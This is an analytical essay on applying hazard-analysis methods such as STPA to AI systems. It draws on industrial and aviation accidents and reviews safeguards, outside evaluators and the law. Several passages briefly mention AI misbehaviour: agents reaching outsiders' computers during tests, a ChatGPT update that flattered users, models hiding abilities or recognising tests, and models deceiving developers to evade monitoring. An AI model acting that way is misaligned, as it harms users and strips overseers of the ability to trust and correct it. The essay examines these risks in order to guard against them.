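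Language models may analyse hazards better when they work with a person. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, 2023) found ChatGPT inadequate for STPA by itself but suggested that it might outperform experts with close human involvement. *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, 2025) also studied people working with a chatbot, with the analyst building the FRAM model through conversation.

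The largest recent test used the car industry's method instead of STPA. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cases from a set of 3,000 that safety engineers had analysed. In each case a car drives off or accelerates when it should not. The model had to describe the danger and then rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how well people could avoid the harm. Those ratings determine how strict the car's safety requirements must be.

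The models nearly always identified who was at risk, but they were poor at rating the danger. The best score for the overall danger level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models rated 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 14.9%.

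Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better at exploring hazards than at rating them, but their figures are less favourable to the models. The best model scored only 0.2 out of 1 on whether its description of the event followed the experts' reasoning and fitted the scenario. A tired reviewer may not notice that a plausible description isn't the one that matters. The study covers only one kind of malfunction, so the models may do better or worse on others.

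### Turning STPA on the analyst

A language model that helps with hazard analysis is itself part of a safety system. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool around language models and then applied STPA to the tool. Its controllers include the model, automatic checks and the engineer who receives the report. The hazards they found include a report released with errors, a model that changes between runs, and an unrecorded request to the model. They turned these findings into eight rules for running the tool and wrote another 21 rules for the analysis it produces.

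They say earlier researchers had overlooked this, but Thomas had already drawn a control structure with a human expert directing ChatGPT. One of the unsafe control actions he identified was the expert accepting a wrong result. The causes he suggested included having so many results that the expert could check them only hastily, and trusting ChatGPT's assurances. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) had also used STPA to identify risks in how engineers work with these models.

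The new tool does prevent the language model from skipping a type of unsafe action without explanation. An ordinary program lists every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill in each one or explain why it does not apply.

However, this works only for commands that the model included in its control structure. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on a car's emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing system. The models averaged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the tool analysed itself, one model listed 48 and another 248. The tool creates four entries for each command, so those totals correspond to 12 and 62 commands. No safety engineers have independently scored the results, so it is unclear whether the longer list includes more real dangers or just divides the same commands more finely.

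Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether the tool could work out its eight operating rules from a description of itself. Two strong models together found all eight, and two weaker ones found three. They conclude that the model's ability limits the result. However, the instructions given to the models already contained the eight rules, so the strong pair may have been repeating them. But the weaker pair found six when it had no instructions, which suggests that the dangers are fairly easy to see in the description. Running the strong pair without the rules would be a better test.

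The scoring was also crude, because a program counted a rule as found if certain words appeared in the analysis. A language model used as a second judge agreed with the program only moderately. To their credit, Tetteh and colleagues reported that an earlier, more impressive result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions.

The 21 rules for writing the analysis have better support. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to make the tool misbehave, for example by inventing a safety standard. With the rules, its average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers also wrote the scoring guide, so the higher score shows that the tool followed their idea of good practice, not that it found more hazards.

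### No likelihoods and no track record

Carlucci and colleagues identify about 50 gaps, 22 unsafe control actions and four patterns of decline, but deliberately do not rank them. A ranking would need records of past incidents, alerts and reviewers' workload, which companies keep private, and any invented numbers would look more reliable than they were. They are right not to rank the problems without this data, but a manager with a limited budget will still have to guess which to fix first.

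Other analysts would also have produced different lists. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and studies outside AI have found only weak to moderate agreement between people using STPA. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI systems. Agreement there could well be lower, because the system boundaries are less settled and what counts as a loss is more disputed.

Both teams argue that hazard analysis finds problems that tests of a model alone would miss. This is clearly true of missing roles and slow approvals, because no test of a chatbot examines a company's approval process. But these may not be the problems most likely to cause harm. Finding out would require comparing the lists of problems with what later went wrong.

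The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 can already be compared informally with the hazards in Carlucci and colleagues' study from a month earlier. The institute's outdated judgement about open internet access closely matches the hazard of safeguards that lag behind a model's abilities. The lack of live monitoring fits the hazard of an agent that outpaces its overseers.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The institute was testing other companies' models and was not the kind of company in the study. Eight hazards worded this broadly would also fit most accidents with an AI agent. A stronger test would copy the fertiliser-plant study, whose STPA team did not know about the fire. Researchers could give analysts the institute's test plans from before July, or OpenAI's release process from before its flattering update, and see whether they identify the decisions that mattered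 and how many false leads they produce. The analysts would have to be people who had not read the news, and any language model used would need training data that ended before the incident.

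## How can people guard against hazards that nobody listed?

Even the best analysts would leave some hazards off their list. Designers can limit the harm from those hazards with measures that work whatever the cause. Each measure takes resources, and it is hard to justify spending them on a danger that nobody can name.

### Measures that work without a complete list

The most direct measure is to stop a system whenever it enters a dangerous state, whatever the cause. A device that cuts off the heat when a reactor's temperature rises too fast needs only a thermometer and a threshold. According to Leveson, the control system at Shell Moerdijk did not stop the process when pressure and temperature became unsafe. It also did not show operators how fast the temperature was rising, which people find hard to judge for themselves.

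A limit works only if something measures the dangerous state, and the few sensors at Moerdijk might have missed the hotspots anyway. A limit also reduces production, because it will sometimes stop a safe process. Managers who tire of false stops may raise the limit or disable it.

AI developers can set similar limits. After its models reached real computers during tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. It now monitors web-search tests in real time, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026). A model without internet access cannot attack a stranger's computer, whatever its reason for trying. But tests without internet access are less realistic, since agents often use the internet in their ordinary work.

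A *safety margin* is a gap between the worst conditions designers expect and the worst the system can withstand. It protects against errors in the estimate even if nobody finds them. Distance is a simple example. At the Texas City refinery, BP had placed trailers too close to a unit that handled very hazardous material, and all 15 people who died in the 2005 explosion were in or near them. Trailers farther away would have been safer whatever caused the explosion. But a margin can be too small if the estimate behind it is badly wrong, as happened with Boeing's tear straps.

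Anthropic blocks some harmless biology questions as a safety margin, so that very few harmful ones get through. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a reply to a critic that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The blogger thezvi reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Looser coupling gives people time to respond to a problem. At Bhopal, refrigerating the stored chemical could have slowed the start of a reaction and given staff longer to deal with it, but the plant had turned the refrigeration off. Leveson attributes this to economic pressure.

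An AI company can gain time to catch problems by holding an agent's code in a queue until someone approves it. Suppose the agent makes 600 changes a day and reviewers can check 400. After ten days, 2,000 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait five days. The company can hire more reviewers, slow the agent down, or let changes through unchecked, which costs the least unless something goes wrong.

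Designers can also choose actions that they can undo. When an update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI could restore the old version within days because it had kept a copy. But it could not undo what users had done on the model's advice. Keeping old versions is much easier than forgoing irreversible actions, such as publishing a model's weights, which outsiders may copy before the developer changes its mind.

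Gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach before somebody notices it. Suppose a fault harms 1 user in 10,000 in the first week, and the company needs a week to find it. A release to 100 million people would harm about 10,000 of them, whereas a first release to 1 million would harm about 100, probably enough for someone to notice. But a fault that harms only 1 user in 10 million has about a 90% chance of harming nobody in the first group, and would then harm about ten people in the full release.

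A small first group may also differ from later users, as Waymo found after first carrying employees on freeways. Amodei says that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners could use them, to strengthen their defences. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a large part of its several-month lead by waiting. The delay gave the partners time to fix weaknesses in their own systems, but people using the models for defence were unlikely to discover every way the public would misuse them.

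### Watching the assumptions

Any design is safe only under certain assumptions, and accidents often follow when one of them stops being true. Leveson therefore proposes *assumption-based leading indicators*. During the hazard analysis, engineers write down the assumptions that the system's safety depends on. For each one, they choose a sign that it may no longer hold, and decide who will watch for that sign and what that person will do if it appears.

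Leveson's example is the catalyst at Moerdijk. The other two rows below apply her idea to cases she does not discuss:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst | The supplier or the pellets' composition changes | Repeat the 1977 test |
| Pilots correct an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds | A test pilot takes more than ten | Reassess the hazard and the single sensor |
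| Agents in a hacking test will leave outsiders alone | The institute starts testing a much stronger model | Reconsider the open internet connection |

People can guard against an unlisted hazard by noticing when something differs from what was tested, which takes far less knowledge than predicting the accident. Even without suspecting hexavalent chromium, Shell's staff could have noticed that they were no longer using the pellets that Shell had tested.

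Companies already have procedures for reviewing planned changes, so indicators are most useful for changes that nobody at the company planned, such as a supplier altering its process. However, indicators work in that case only if the supplier tells the company about the change.

People cannot write down an assumption they do not know they are making. The designers and operators at Moerdijk all treated the nitrogen flow as unimportant, and the work instructions left it out. Even an obvious assumption can be one of hundreds, and checking them all after every small change would be expensive. Leveson chose the catalyst example knowing how the accident happened, so it does not show that engineers would have picked the right indicators beforehand.

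A company that argues in writing that its product is safe has already listed many of its assumptions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. In that case, test scores would be a poor indicator, because they could stay high after the assumption had failed.

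Some assumptions are much easier to check. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters that guard against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. An automatic program that regularly sent forbidden requests through every route to the model and alerted staff to any that were answered would probably have found the gap sooner.

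### How airliners became safe

Commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. In a review of a book about airline near misses, Downer notes that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how engineers manage to build systems that fail less than once in a billion hours when they cannot show by testing that a system is that reliable.

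Downer argues that aviation regulators guard against unlisted hazards mainly by relying on the record of earlier aircraft. They look at how an existing design has performed, satisfy themselves that the proposed changes will not make it worse, and expect the new aircraft to do about as well. This works because manufacturers have spent almost seventy years refining the same basic design. Fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically, and composite materials both promised to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers did not put them in airliners until air forces had used them for decades.

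Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for 20 hours a day, so even very rare faults eventually appear. Investigators find the cause, sometimes after years of searching the ocean floor, and engineers correct it. The corrections tend to be specific, such as changing the shape of a window, so they help only if the next aircraft resembles the last.

Unlike most airliners, Concorde had a new wing shape, special alloys to withstand the heat of supersonic flight and a very high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and in 27 years they made about 50,000 flights. One crashed near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

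The arithmetic supports Downer's claim, although one crash seems too little evidence for it. He cites an estimate that someone would have to take a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years before their chance of dying in a crash passed 50%. That is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. Even if Concorde's true risk had been ten times higher, at 1 in a million, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 5%.

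Downer's account is less clear about what counts as a new design. Many aviation engineers regard the switch to composites as a radical innovation, whereas Downer considers it cautious because air forces had tried composites first. The 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades, yet one software addition caused two crashes.

Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats those crashes as avoidable and discusses them alongside the case of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that lost a section of its fuselage in January 2024, apparently because workers had left out bolts. Regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but they cannot define exactly what a light modification is. Safety therefore depends partly on managers who will give up or delay profitable innovations without being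 able to prove the benefit of doing so.

### When the product changes every few months

AI companies gather experience much faster than aircraft manufacturers, because a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users every week. But their designs are not stable, because a new model may come from a new round of training, which can remove an old fault or bring back one that developers thought they had fixed.

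If a company replaces its model every four months and a harm takes six months to become visible, its engineers will be studying a model that most people have stopped using. This may become more common as development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an outside finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

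Investigations of AI models also identify causes less precisely. Engineers could redesign the Comet's windows after its crashes, but OpenAI could only say which changes it believed had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Anthropic nevertheless uses an argument like the aviation regulators'. In its risk report, it claims that experience with its earlier models suggests severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. That experience is reasonable evidence to the extent that the newer models resemble the earlier ones. Anthropic also warns in the report that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, which would weaken the comparison.

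Companies could keep updating their models but carry the same permissions, filters, incident records and tests from one model to the next. They could also make fewer changes in each update so that they can trace a fault. This would slow improvement, and it would work better against sudden harms than slow ones, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on a chatbot.

### Monitoring and outside evaluators

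Anthropic's risk report divides the safeguards on the company's use of its own models into two groups. The first includes monitoring for problems after a model has acted. The second blocks actions, for example by confining the model to a sealed environment or requiring someone to review its code before the company accepts it. Monitoring afterwards may be enough when staff can reverse the action, but it comes too late when they can't. Blocking is more disruptive because it also delays harmless work.

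Outsiders can question beliefs that everybody inside a company shares. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

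This kind of reassurance lasts only while the models stay limited, and Anthropic is working to make them more capable. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs a good measure of capability, but such measures are becoming less useful. According to the commentary for security specialists, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had *saturated*, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

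Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had said that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion.

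METR described its October review, which relied only on Anthropic's internal report, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a new arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that these staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need permission to publish.

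The main drawback is commercial secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project that began before this arrangement, the researchers say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a fair reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

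METR depends on companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this access is subject to company policies, and that the arrangement gives evaluators far less independence than bank examiners have. Reuters reports that experts are similarly concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, although METR's criticism in May and October suggests that this has not stopped it from disagreeing.

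### What the law expects people to foresee

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide *high-risk* systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also consider misuse that they could reasonably expect, but they don't have to foresee every risk. They have to deal only with risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate information.

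The provider first judges what is reasonably foreseeable. Many providers assess their own compliance, while others, including makers of some biometric systems, need approval from an outside body. National authorities can later demand the documents and disagree with the provider's judgment, and the company can challenge their decision in court. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

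The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable", so a court may have to decide after an accident what a competent provider should have foreseen. Hindsight can influence any ruling made after an accident, including the one against Shell over Moerdijk.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address risks that their first analysis missed. They must collect information about how a system performs after release, evaluate any other risks this information reveals, and report serious incidents. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

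Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document every new model, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce *systemic risks*, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risks are defined to include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety. A voluntary code of practice lists four: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow it also look for others. Developers make the first judgement, but the Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office, can overrule them.

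California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower range of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with mass-casualty weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover a model whose flattery did a little harm to each of a million users.

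Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting these risks. Each developer writes its own, so it largely decides what to look for. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report some incidents before anyone is hurt. For example, they must report when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Such reports resemble a leading indicator, but they depend on the developer noticing the deception.

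### Not building the system

The only complete protection against a system's accidents is not to have the system. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what society would lose without it. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some genetic research and the shipping of dangerous cargoes, and keep but improve airliners and chemical plants.

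The most obvious objection to not building a hazardous system is that the alternatives do harm too. A country that closes its reactors may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people even when the power stations work normally. So anyone who decides not to build needs to estimate the harm from the likely substitute as well as from the accident they would prevent.

Another objection is that a ban on passenger aircraft after the 51 fatal accidents of 1929 would have stopped engineers from learning how to make them safe. But each of those crashes killed relatively few people, most of whom had chosen to fly. Learning by trial and error is much harder to defend when one error could make a region uninhabitable. Downer adds that reactors are too few and too varied to build up a service record like that of airliners. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* argues that reactors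 should become much smaller so that the industry can learn by making many of them. Its argument mainly concerns cost, but many identical small reactors would also provide more of the experience that Downer thinks is missing.

AI developers often object that somebody else will build the system anyway. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards much more effectively if it is among the leading companies. This may be true, but every competitor can say the same, so the argument doesn't show that the industry should continue. A rule for all companies would answer the objection better than one company's restraint. Amodei has also argued that governments should have the power to block the release of models.

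Perrow's option also applies to parts of a system. A developer can build a model without giving it access to a bank's payment system, and a tester can measure its hacking skills without an open connection. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could have put its agents' tools in the simulated network beforehand. This would have taken extra work and might have lowered the scores of agents that needed something the institute had not thought to include.
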